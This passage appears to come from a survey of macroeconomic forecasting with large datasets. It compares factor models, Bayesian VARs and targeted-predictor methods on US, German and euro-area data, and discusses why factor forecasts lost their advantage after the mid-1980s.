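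The short sample also favoured simple models. The first forecasts were estimated from about 40 usable quarters. With two lags, each quarterly AR has two slope coefficients, the factor regression has four and the VAR equation six. By the earlier formula, sampling error adds roughly 5 percent to the error variance of the AR, 11 percent to that of the factor regression and 18 percent to that of the VAR. So a factor model could beat the VAR here simply by having fewer coefficients. With only 17 one-quarter forecasts and four separate one-year periods, the evaluation can't support a firm ranking.

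### Germany and the euro area over longer periods

Pirschel and Wolters (2015), in *Forecasting with Large Datasets*, used a larger dataset of 123 quarterly German series and a 15-year rolling window to forecast 11 variables from late 1994 to 2013. Their benchmark was an AR, so their results bear only indirectly on small VARs. The table gives relative MSEs, first for all 11 variables together and then for three of them. The combined MSEs divide each variable's squared errors by its variance.

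| Target | Quarters ahead | Factors added to a direct AR | Bayesian FAVAR | Large Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 variables | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| | 4 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| | 8 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| GDP | 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | 4 | 1.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | 8 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| | 4 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | 8 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
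| Consumer price inflation | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| | 4 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | 8 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The first method is the closest to Stock and Watson's. For industrial production up to a year ahead, it does about as well as theirs did in the United States. For the 11 variables together, it improves forecasts one quarter ahead, makes no difference a year ahead and makes them considerably worse two years ahead. One reason may be that Pirschel and Wolters forecast growth in a single distant quarter instead of average growth up to that date. Growth in a quarter two years away is largely unpredictable, so a regression estimated on 60 quarters mostly adds noise. Shrinkage reduces the loss of accuracy, as the other two columns show.

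German GDP growth is hard to forecast at any horizon, since one quarter's growth is almost no help in predicting the next. At short horizons, a model that used only the ifo business climate index, which comes from a monthly survey of about 7,000 firms, clearly beat every large-dataset method for GDP. None of the large-dataset methods would have helped to forecast the 2008 slump either.

Pirschel and Wolters also looked for the best specification in hindsight. A dynamic factor model with the ideal numbers of factors and lags would have beaten everything else by a wide margin, but they could not find that specification in advance using information criteria, past forecast errors or an average over many specifications. This is a good reason to be wary of results where the number of factors was chosen after the fact, including the two-factor and one-factor columns above.

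*Point and Density Forecasts for the Euro Area Using Bayesian VARs* (Berg and Henzel, 2014) compares small and large models more fairly by giving both the same information. It uses 22 quarterly series to estimate 20 small VARs, each containing GDP growth, inflation and one of the other series, and averages their forecasts. It compares this average with forecasts from Bayesian FAVARs and from a single Bayesian VAR with all 22 series. The forecasts cover 1991 to 2011 and use a 15-year rolling window. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points, for quarterly changes that are not annualised.

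| Model | Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | Inflation, 4 quarters | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth or inflation | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| AR | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Average of 20 small VARs | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| FAVAR, three factors | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Large Bayesian VAR | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

For GDP one quarter ahead, the FAVAR's MSE is about 29 percent lower than that of the averaged small VARs, and the large VAR's is about 38 percent lower. A year ahead, the gains over the small VARs are still above 20 percent, but only because the small VARs do so badly. At that horizon, a forecast of constant growth does as well as the large VAR and slightly better than the FAVAR. For inflation, the models with more than one variable are about equally accurate one quarter ahead, and the FAVAR is the most accurate a year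 ahead. Most of the differences among these models are not statistically significant.

Berg and Henzel did not shrink the small VARs, and each equation has 13 coefficients to estimate from 60 quarters or fewer. Averaging across the 20 models removes only some of the resulting noise, because they all include the same lags of GDP and inflation. The forecasts being compared therefore use the same information but differ in shrinkage, and a well-shrunk small VAR might have closed part of the gap.

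The ranking also depends on whether the forecaster needs a single number or a density forecast, which gives a probability for every possible outcome. Berg and Henzel scored both. On density forecasts, the large VAR lost much of its advantage because it gave too little probability to outcomes that then occurred, while the averaged small VARs ranked higher than they had on single-number forecasts. The FAVARs did well on both.

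## How many series and how many factors are enough?

Suppose a forecaster has 20 series, each equal to a common factor $f$ plus its own disturbance. The factor and the disturbances are independent, each with variance one. The average of the series is $f$ plus an error with variance 0.05. A statistical agency then publishes 20 sub-indexes of a single price index. Each sub-index also equals $f$ plus a disturbance with variance one, but half of that variance comes from a shock $g$ that all the sub-indexes share. Averaging the sub-indexes reduces their separate noise but not $g$, so their average has an error variance of 0.525. The table shows how well the forecaster can measure $f$, with every estimate scaled so that $f$ has a weight of one.

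| Estimate of $f$ | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Average of the first 20 series | 0.050 |
| Average of all 40 | 0.144 |
| First principal component of all 40 | 0.174 |
| Best weighted sum of the two group averages | 0.046 |

The principal component does worse than the plain average because it gives more weight to whatever adds variance, as $g$ does. It weights each sub-index 27 percent more heavily than each of the other series. The sub-indexes contain a little information about $f$, but using it properly means giving them less than a tenth of the other group's weight.

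A forecaster who also keeps the second principal component can recover most of the lost accuracy. The two components contain both group averages, so a regression on them can give weights close to the best ones. This requires estimating one more coefficient. How many series to use therefore depends partly on how many factors the forecaster is willing to keep.

### Panels that grow in the wrong direction

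Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, argue that macroeconomic series come from a few categories, such as production, prices and interest rates, and that once a panel has the most informative series in each category, further additions tend to be noisier and more closely related to series already there. Of their 147 monthly US series, 115 had a disturbance whose correlation with that of another series exceeded 0.5. The series also differed greatly in how much they had in common with the rest. Six factors explained 80 percent of the variance of an employment index from a survey of purchasing managers, but only 8 percent of the variance of utilities' output.

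They simulated 12,150 kinds of panel, mixing "clean" series with noisy ones and with series whose disturbances were correlated with those of the clean group. They scored each forecast much as Stock and Watson did, by how closely it matched the forecast from the true factors. Starting from 20 clean series, adding another clean one raised the score by just under a point out of 100, while each of the first few correlated series lowered it by about two-thirds of a point. Noisy series with unrelated disturbances helped at first, but the estimated benefit peaked at about 11 series.

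A second set of simulations had no correlated disturbances. Two independent factors drove the panel. Target A depended only on the first factor and target B only on the second. The table gives the squared difference between the forecast and the best possible forecast, relative to the size of the best possible forecast.

| Panel | Series | Factors used | Error, target A | Error, target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
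| Series driven by factor 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| Series driven by factor 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Both groups | 40 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| Both groups | 40 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 40 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Both, plus 60 weakly related series | 100 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Both, plus 60 weakly related series | 100 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| The same 100, plus 40 of pure noise | 140 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

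Factor 1 dominates the 40-series panel because it has the stronger effect on its series, so a forecaster who keeps only one component learns nothing about target B. Boivin and Ng use the term oversampling for a panel that contains more information about some factors than others. The problem disappears with two components, and adding series beyond 40 modestly improves forecasts of target B alone.

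### Thirty-three series against 147

Boivin and Ng then forecast Stock and Watson's eight targets twelve months ahead, from 1970 to 1998. They let the BIC choose up to six factors and compared the results with those of a four-lag AR. To thin out the panel, they removed the estimated factors from each series and dropped a series if its remainder was the closest or second-closest match to another's, which left 33 series. They also tried weighting the series and estimating factors from one category at a time. The figures below are averages of four ratios, which are evidently relative MSEs, since they are close to Stock and Watson's.

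| Series used for the factors | Number | Real activity | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Thinned, using the whole sample to choose | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Thinned, using only past data to choose | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Full panel, less weight on correlated series | 147 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mainly output, employment, trade and consumption | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Interest rates, prices, money, exchange rates | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
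| Housing, inventories, orders, stock prices | 41 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

The 33 series beat the full panel for real activity only when Boivin and Ng chose them with data from the whole period, which no forecaster could have done. That result also depends on how many factors they removed before comparing the remainders. When they removed three instead of six, the ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.94. When chosen from past data, 33 series matched the full panel for real activity and had an MSE about 5 percent higher for inflation. Since this smaller panel left out more than three-quarters of the series, the result shows that most of the series were redundant rather than harmful.

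The best forecasts of real activity came from the 46 financial and price series, with an MSE 17 percent below the full panel's. Factors from output and employment series did not improve on the AR. This fits Stock and Watson's finding that most of the gain for real activity came from the second factor, which partly tracks interest rate spreads. Such a factor is harder to estimate in a panel dominated by real series. But the same 46 series produced worse inflation forecasts than the AR, so no one subset suits every target. A forecaster in 1970 would also have had to guess which category to use.

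### Counting the factors in a panel

Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed the most widely used criteria for the number of factors in 2002. They work as follows:

1. For each number of factors $k$ from zero to some maximum, estimate $k$ principal components and compute $V(k)$, the average squared part of the panel that they leave unexplained.
2. Add a penalty that rises with $k$, giving $IC(k)=\ln V(k)+k\,g(N,T)$, where $N$ is the number of series and $T$ the number of months.
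3. Choose the $k$ with the lowest $IC(k)$.

Armah and Swanson (2008), in *Seeing Inside the Black Box*, set out the three versions of the penalty:

$$g_1=\frac{N+T}{NT}\ln\frac{NT}{N+T},\qquad g_2=\frac{N+T}{NT}\ln m,\qquad g_3=\frac{\ln m}{m},$$

where $m$ is the smaller of $N$ and $T$. With 100 series and 200 months, the penalties are 0.063, 0.069 and 0.046. Another factor must therefore reduce the unexplained variance by about 6, 7 or 4.5 percent to be worth adding.

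These thresholds exceed the share of variance that noise alone can explain. If the disturbances are independent with equal variances, the leading component of pure noise explains about $(1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt T)^2$ of the variance, which is 2.9 percent here. In the earlier hundred-series example, the first component halves the unexplained variance and the second lowers it by only about 3 percent, so all three criteria select one factor. As $N$ and $T$ both grow, the penalties shrink more slowly than the share that noise can explain, so the criteria eventually include a pervasive factor while still excluding noise.

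The criteria for choosing the number of factors don't take the forecast target into account. Suppose that five of the 100 series measure housing and share a factor that explains half their variance, or 2.5 percent of the panel's total. Even if other factors have explained 40 percent of the total, the housing factor accounts for only about 4 percent of what is left, so it fails every criterion, though it may be the most useful factor for forecasting housing starts.

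Using too few factors tends to raise forecast error more than using too many. In Boivin and Ng's 40-series panel, using three factors instead of two raised the error for target B from 0.30 to 0.31, while using one raised it to 1.07. It therefore makes sense to estimate more factors than the panel criteria suggest, then use the BIC to select among them in the forecasting equation, which, unlike those criteria, takes the target into account. Boivin and Ng did this with six factors, and the BIC usually selected two.

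### Selecting series for the target

Groen and Kapetanios, in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, suggest that Bayesian regressions and forecast combinations sometimes beat factor models because principal components are computed without using the target variable. One remedy is to choose the series by how well they predict the target, then compute the factors from those series. Bai and Ng tried two ways of doing this in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* (2006; journal version 2008).

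Hard thresholding, the simpler method, tests each series separately. The forecaster regresses the target on four of its own lags and the series, and keeps the series if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold such as 1.65. This can select many series that contain nearly the same information. Least angle regression considers the series together. It starts with a forecast of zero and raises the coefficient on the series most correlated with the target until a second series is equally correlated with the remaining error. It then moves both coefficients, keeping the two correlations equal, until a third series is equally correlated, and so on. The series are ranked by the order in which they enter. Bai and Ng combined this method with an elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty so that closely related series can enter together, and computed principal components from the first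 30 series.

They used 132 monthly series and forecast from 1970 to 2003, repeating the selection at each date using only past data. The table gives MSEs relative to an AR with four lags (the draft labels them "RMSE", for relative mean squared error). The last column gives results for a regression that uses the five top-ranked series directly.

| Target | Months ahead | Factors from all 132 | Factors from series with t above 1.65 | Factors from the top 30 | Top five, no factors |
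|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| | 6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| | 24 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Personal income | 12 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Retail sales | 12 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Employment | 12 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Forecasts using factors from the top 30 series had an MSE 4 to 13 percent lower than those using factors from the full panel in seven of the eight rows. For retail sales, the remaining row, the MSE was 5 percent higher. Hard thresholding improved inflation forecasts one month ahead but worsened them at longer horizons. Bai and Ng also added the square of every series as a candidate. With factors from the best 30 of these candidates, the relative MSE for inflation fell to 0.52 a year ahead but rose to 0.56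 two years ahead, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary factors at two years.

The selection step can overfit. If all 132 series were irrelevant, about 13 would still pass a threshold of 1.65 by chance, and a factor built from them would fit past data better than it should. In the inflation test, an average of 58 series passed at the one-month horizon and 81 at the twelve-month horizon. Bai and Ng conclude that more series have predictive power at long horizons, but some of the increase may be spurious because overlapping twelve-month errors inflate t-statistics that do not correct for them.

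The gains also depended on the settings and the period. With a heavier ridge penalty, the top 30 series gave a relative MSE of 0.62 for inflation a year ahead, no better than the full panel. In forecasts for the 1990s, selecting the top 30 raised the relative MSE from 1.06 to 1.42 for industrial production and from 0.95 to 1.15 for employment.

### Three passes of least squares

Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *The three-pass regression filter*, keep all the series but let the target determine their weights. With one relevant factor, the method consists of three sets of ordinary regressions:

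1. For each series, regress its values over time on the target's value one period later. The slope measures how closely the series is related to the future target.
2. For each month, regress that month's values of all the series on these slopes. The coefficient is the estimated factor for the month.
3. Regress the target on the factor, and use the latest value of the factor to forecast.

The forecaster can find a second factor by repeating the procedure, using the errors of the first forecast instead of the target in the first step.

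In the 40-series panel with target B, series driven by factor 1 are unrelated to the target, so their slopes are close to zero and they get almost no weight. The filter can therefore find factor 2 by estimating only one factor, whereas principal components needed two. Kelly and Pruitt prove that the filter's forecast approaches the best possible one as the numbers of series and periods grow. The forecaster has to specify only how many factors matter for the target, not how many drive the panel.

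In a finite sample, the estimated slopes of irrelevant series are not exactly zero. The filter gives positive weights to series that happened to move with the target and negative weights to those that happened to move against it, so the estimated factor fits past data even when none of the series can predict the target. For $N$ independent series of pure noise and $T$ months, random matrix theory gives an in-sample $R^2$ of about $N/(N+T)$, which is one-third with 100 series and 200 months. In that case, the filter's forecasts have an expected squared error about 22 percent higher than a forecast that ignores the series. Least squares on all 100 series would raise the error by 101 percent. A single principal component would raise it by only 0.5 percent, because its weights do not depend on the target. Kelly and Pruitt's proof relies on factors that move many series, so that the common signal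 outweighs these chance correlations.

*Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter* (Jat and Padha, 2024, revised December 2025) extends the method to series that depend nonlinearly on the factors. A more flexible relationship can capture more of the signal, but it is also more prone to fitting noise.

### Observable stand-ins for factors

Armah and Swanson replace the factors with a few actual series. They first estimate the factors from the whole panel, then check how closely each series follows some combination of them. One statistic, $A(j)$, counts how often the gap between series $j$ and its closest combination is too large to be estimation error. Another, $M(j)$, uses the largest gap. The series with the smallest values serve as proxies and enter the forecasting regression directly. In the version that worked best, the forecaster picks the proxies before the forecasts begin and doesn't change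 them from month to month.

They tested this on the 2005 edition of the Stock-Watson data, with targets that included industrial production, employment and consumer prices. Forecasts with proxies often had a lower MSE than those from both a standard factor model and simple linear models at 1, 3 and 12 months, but the estimated factors did better at 24 months. The $A(j)$ statistic worked better than $M(j)$, and using one proxy worked better than using as many proxies as estimated factors. The chosen series included stock prices and dividends, the one-year Treasury rate, housing activity, industrial production and an exchange rate.

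Using a single series as a proxy for a factor avoids the error from estimating the factor but adds the series' own idiosyncratic noise. In the hundred-series example, the added noise matters more, so a forecast from one series has an expected squared error of 1.51, against 1.015 for a forecast from the average. When one proxy does forecast better, either it follows the factor unusually closely or its own movements help to predict the target. The second explanation seems plausible for stock prices and interest rates, which respond to news about the future. Selecting proxies this way carries less risk of overfitting than selecting targeted predictors, because the statistics compare the series with the factors and not with the target.

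### How many variables should a VAR have?

A Bayesian VAR has no factors to count, but the forecaster still has to choose how many variables to include. Koop (2011), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, compared systems of 3, 20, 40 and 168 quarterly US series, using four lags and data from 1959 to 2008. The three core variables were GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The forecasts were all direct and began in 1970.

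Koop also varied the type of shrinkage, using stochastic search variable selection as well as versions of the Minnesota prior. Stochastic search gives each coefficient two possible priors, one that holds it very close to zero and one that leaves it nearly free, and estimates the probability of each from the data. The table gives MSEs relative to a random walk, with an expanding window. The Minnesota columns use a traditional version of the prior, which allows correlated errors only among the three core variables. The factor model adds one lag of three factors to the three-variable VAR.

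| Target | Quarters ahead | 3, no shrinkage | 3, variable selection | 20, Minnesota | 40, Minnesota | 168, Minnesota | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| | 4 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
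| | 4 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Moving from three unshrunk variables to 20 shrunk ones lowers the MSE in every row, and going beyond 20 helps only with GDP. This agrees with Bańbura and colleagues' finding that about 20 variables capture most of the gain. Koop also tested a well-shrunk three-variable VAR, which their study lacked. One quarter ahead, the 20-variable system still beats the small VAR with variable selection, by 9 percent for GDP, 17 percent for prices and 39 percent for the funds rate. A year ahead, the small VAR is about as good for GDP and better for prices and the funds rate, so most of the apparent benefit of more data at that horizon came from shrinkage.

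The factor model was not the best method in any of Koop's comparisons. But it was estimated without shrinkage, which was a serious handicap in the tests with a ten-year rolling window. With four lags of each factor, every equation had 24 slope coefficients to estimate from at most 40 quarters, and the relative MSE for GDP one quarter ahead was 3.10.

Small systems look even better when the forecaster needs a whole probability distribution. In Koop's 24 comparisons, which covered both point and density forecasts, three-variable VARs won nine and each of the larger sizes won five. The prior that Bańbura and colleagues use did particularly badly on densities with 168 variables, because it requires estimates of 14,196 error variances and covariances. For consumer prices one quarter ahead, the model with this prior gave reasonable point forecasts, with a relative MSE of 0.33, but its density forecasts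 spread probability over far too wide a range.

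## Why did the advantage shrink after the mid-1980s?

Factor forecasts lost most of their advantage around the mid-1980s, when US output and inflation became much more stable, a change economists call the Great Moderation. Averages over 1970 to 1998, such as those in Stock and Watson's 2002 test, obscure this loss because they combine the years before and after it.

### Before and after 1985

*(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico, 2009) compares forecasts for 1971–1984 with forecasts for 1985–2002. It forecasts nine targets using 131 monthly series and a ten-year rolling window. The naive benchmark is a constant, so it predicts average growth for output and an average change for inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The factor forecast adds common factors to an AR. The table gives twelve-month-ahead MSEs relative to the naive forecast's, and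 the last two columns divide the factor forecast's MSE by the AR's.

| Target | AR, to 1984 | AR, from 1985 | Factors, to 1984 | Factors, from 1985 | Factors/AR, to 1984 | Factors/AR, from 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer prices | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| Consumer prices | 0.87 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.92 | 1.37 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
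| Personal income | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Unemployment | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Employment | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.27 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| Ten-year interest rate | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 1.41 |

Before 1985 the factor forecast beat the AR for eight of the nine targets. Afterwards it beat the AR for only two, by 7 and 3 percent. The test includes no small VAR, but Stock and Watson had found that a small VAR and an AR were about equally accurate for real activity. For the real-activity targets, the last two columns are therefore a reasonable guide to how the factor model would have compared with a small VAR.

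The advantage shrank less at short horizons. One month ahead, the factor forecast's MSE for consumer prices was about 10 percent below the AR's in both periods. For unemployment, the gain shrank from 27 to 11 percent. D'Agostino and colleagues also averaged forecasts from 130 small models, each adding one series to the AR. For production a year ahead, the average's MSE rose from 0.76 to 0.99 times the AR's, which made it about as accurate as the AR.

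Factor forecasts remained at least as accurate in absolute terms as before. For production a year ahead, their RMSE fell from about 4.3 to 3.7 percentage points, but the naive forecast's RMSE fell much further, from 6.6 to 3.4. Results for the whole period can therefore mislead. The factor forecast's relative MSE for production was 0.63 over all 32 years but 1.22 over the last 18. The first 14 years dominate the whole-period ratio because they contain three-quarters of the naive forecast's squared errors.

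Inflation forecasts based on judgement also lost their advantage over naive forecasts. At the four-quarter horizon, the MSE of the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts relative to a naive forecast rose from 0.23 in 1975–1984 to 1.18 in 1985–1999. The relative MSE of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects private forecasts, rose from 0.32 to 1.82. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) reports that the survey beat no-change forecasts of inflation for the current quarter but not for two to five quarters ahead.

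The evidence for output is weaker. The survey's relative MSE at the same horizon rose from 0.46 to 0.74. D'Agostino and colleagues count this as a lost advantage because 0.74 does not differ significantly from one, but with only 60 quarters of data, a real gain of that size could easily be statistically insignificant.

### Later tests of the break

The choice to split the sample at 1985 was a judgment call, and a difference between two periods can arise by chance. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2007) made both criticisms in *Has models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed* and tested directly for a change. They added one predictor at a time to an AR for industrial production or consumer prices, forecast a year ahead, and tracked the difference in MSE over moving ten-year windows.

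Interest rates, the interest rate spread, stock prices and money growth helped to forecast output in the 1970s but stopped helping around the start of the 1980s. Unemployment and capacity utilisation remained useful for longer. For inflation, most of the useful predictors stopped helping around 1984. Real-time data show a similar pattern, although the early gains were somewhat weaker for most predictors. These dates are approximate because each window covers ten years, but they suggest that the decline for output began before the Great Moderation.

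*Boosting High Dimensional Predictive Regressions with Time Varying Parameters* (2019) repeats the comparison for many series, with a four-lag AR as the benchmark. Diffusion index forecasts beat the AR for most series between 1971 and 1982, but did worse than it for about half of them during the Great Moderation. Large gains over the AR returned after the Great Moderation for a boosting method whose coefficients can change over time, especially at long horizons. The same method with fixed coefficients gained much less.

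### A less predictable target or a weaker model?

Let $S$ be the variance of the part of the target that the data could predict, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the rest. Suppose a model captures a share $k$ of $S$ and adds sampling error of $c\sigma^2$. Its MSE relative to a constant forecast is

$$\frac{(1-k)S+(1+c)\sigma^2}{S+\sigma^2}.$$

For example, when $S=\sigma^2$, a factor model with $k=1$ and $c=0.10$ has a relative MSE of 0.55, and an AR with $k=0.4$ and $c=0.02$ has one of 0.81, so the factor model's MSE is about a third lower. If $S$ falls to a tenth of $\sigma^2$, the relative MSEs become 1.00 and 0.98, and the factor model loses its whole advantage. It still captures everything predictable, but too little is now predictable to offset the error from estimating its extra coefficients.

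A smaller advantage over the AR therefore does not by itself show that the factors stopped working. D'Agostino and colleagues argue that the large models declined more sharply because the relationships between series changed, rather than how each series depends on its own past. That may be right for production, where the AR was hardly better than the naive forecast in either period. But a fall in $S$ alone would also hurt the large models most, because they have more coefficients.

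Employment gives clearer evidence that the factor model itself lost its advantage. The AR's relative MSE fell from 0.82 to 0.58, so employment growth was still quite predictable, but adding the factors raised the MSE by 24 percent. For consumer prices, the AR also became worse than a constant, which is consistent with prices having become harder to predict, though unstable coefficients could produce the same result.

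### What changed in the economy?

For the advantage to decline, the shocks common to many series, which large datasets help to measure, must have shrunk more than the others. If every shock had shrunk in the same proportion, $S$ and $\sigma^2$ would have fallen together and the relative MSE would have stayed the same.

*Bayesian Singular Value Regularization via a Cumulative Shrinkage Process* (2020) provides some evidence that shocks affecting many sectors of US industry became smaller after 1984. It broadly supports an earlier finding by Foerster and colleagues that sector-specific shocks became relatively more important, but suggests that the change was smaller than they estimated.

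To separate the effect of changes in the shocks from that of changes in the coefficients, D'Agostino and colleagues fitted a VAR to three factors and each target, separately for each period. They then simulated data using the coefficients from one period and the error variances from the other.

| Coefficients | Error variances | Consumer prices | Industrial production | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
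| Early | Early | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Late | Late | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Early | Late | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Late | Early | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The relative MSE changes much more with the coefficients than with the variances. Most of the other targets behave similarly, but for producer prices the late coefficients do not worsen the relative MSE when combined with the early variances.

Monetary policy is one possible reason for the change in coefficients. Suppose inflation depends on demand pressure $x_t$ and the interest rate $r_t$:

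$$\pi_{t+1}=a x_t-b r_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

If the central bank sets $r_t=\theta(a/b)x_t$, this becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}=(1-\theta)a x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

With $a=1$ and unit variances, half the variance of inflation is predictable when the bank does nothing ($\theta=0$), but only about 4 percent is when it offsets most of the pressure ($\theta=0.8$). Demand affects inflation as strongly as before, but a regression no longer detects the effect. In an earlier version of their paper, Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico found that real activity, and housing in particular, had lost its power to predict inflation, which is the pattern this offsetting would produce. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) adds that the Federal Reserve's response to price shocks was more aggressive and longer-lasting during the Great Moderation.

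Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, describe an experiment by Benati and Surico, who simulated an economy in which only the central bank's response to inflation changed. VARs fitted to the data before and after the change had different coefficients and error variances in every equation. Better policy can therefore look like smaller shocks, but the simulation cannot show that policy was the actual cause. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that coefficients in a linear VAR can drift merely because the underlying economy is nonlinear, even if policy doesn't change.

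Giannone and colleagues link the decline for real activity to the term spread, the gap between long and short interest rates. This fits Stock and Watson's 2002 results, in which the factor behind most of the gain for real activity partly tracked such spreads. If the spread stopped predicting output, factor forecasts would lose much of their advantage over an AR.

The early gains may also have depended on a few large recessions. The US was officially in recession for 38 of the 168 months from 1971 to 1984, but only 16 of the 216 months from 1985 to 2002. A model that was good at predicting downturns therefore had little chance to outperform others in the later period. D'Agostino and colleagues expect the advantage of better forecasts to return when stability ends.

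The gains from large datasets probably return in some recessions, but a forecaster cannot count on them in the next one. *A Millennium of UK Business Cycles* (2025) measures how much of output a VAR can predict and finds a long decline, interrupted by the 2008 financial crisis. The boosting results also improve after the Great Moderation, but that period includes a recovery as well as a recession. But none of Pirschel and Wolters's large-dataset methods would have helped to forecast Germany's 2008 slump.

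### Why factors can survive when the forecast fails

A factor forecast can break in three places: the loadings, the way the factors evolve, and the persistence of the idiosyncratic components. With one lag in the factors, $F_{t+1}=\Phi F_t+\eta_{t+1}$, the forecast of series $i$ is

$$\hat x_{i,t+h}=\lambda_i'\Phi^hF_t+\text{a forecast of } e_{i,t+h}.$$

Suppose 100 series each have a loading of 1 on a single factor, and the loadings then change by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any one series may now respond very differently to the factor, but the average loading moves by only about 0.05, so the average of the panel still tracks the factor. A change in $\Phi$ also leaves the relationship between series and factors in the same month intact, but it changes the forecasting equation of every series at once. If the factor's quarterly persistence falls from 0.9 to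 0.7, the correct coefficient for forecasting a year ahead falls from 0.66 to 0.24.

Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, looked for these changes in 144 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2006, with a break at the start of 1984. At the 5 percent level, they rejected the hypothesis of stable loadings for 41 percent of the series. In equations forecasting a year ahead, they rejected the hypothesis of stable coefficients on the factors for 72 percent. Because the forecasting coefficients broke much more often than the loadings, they suspect that how the factors evolve changed.

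The factors could still be estimated well despite the break. Four factors from the whole sample almost completely reproduced the three from either half, with squared canonical correlations of at least 0.91. The fourth factor was needed because, when many loadings change in a related way, principal components use an extra factor to describe the difference between the periods. *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* (Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2012) proves that principal components tolerate larger changes in the loadings than earlier theory suggested. In the paper's simulations, such changes did little harm to the estimated factors or the forecasts but distorted the estimated number of factors more.

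The natural remedy is to estimate the factors from all the data and the forecasting coefficients from recent data only. After 1984, this lowered the average MSE by 25 percent compared with estimating the coefficients from the whole sample. Estimating the factors from recent data too raised the average MSE by 7 percent. The published errors imply the following shares of variance explained a year ahead.

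| Target | Before 1984, own coefficients | After, whole-sample coefficients | After, own coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Industrial production | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Employment | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Consumer prices | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

These figures suggest that much of the later failure came from outdated coefficients, and that the targets remained fairly predictable. However, they measure in-sample fit, which overstates the benefit of separate coefficients. Fitting nine coefficients separately to each half of the sample would lower the MSE by about 5 percent even if nothing had changed, and by more when the forecast periods overlap. A forecaster in 1985 also lacked the later data needed to estimate the new coefficients.

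### Letting the model change

A rolling window discards old data gradually, so it adapts slowly. With the ten-year window that D'Agostino and colleagues used, every forecast made before 1995 still relied partly on data from before 1985. A shorter window would adapt faster, but discarding data had already raised the average error in Stock and Watson's test with 131 series. *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (Stock and Watson, 1994) found widespread instability across 5,700 pairs of US series, but models with changing coefficients had limited success exploiting it.

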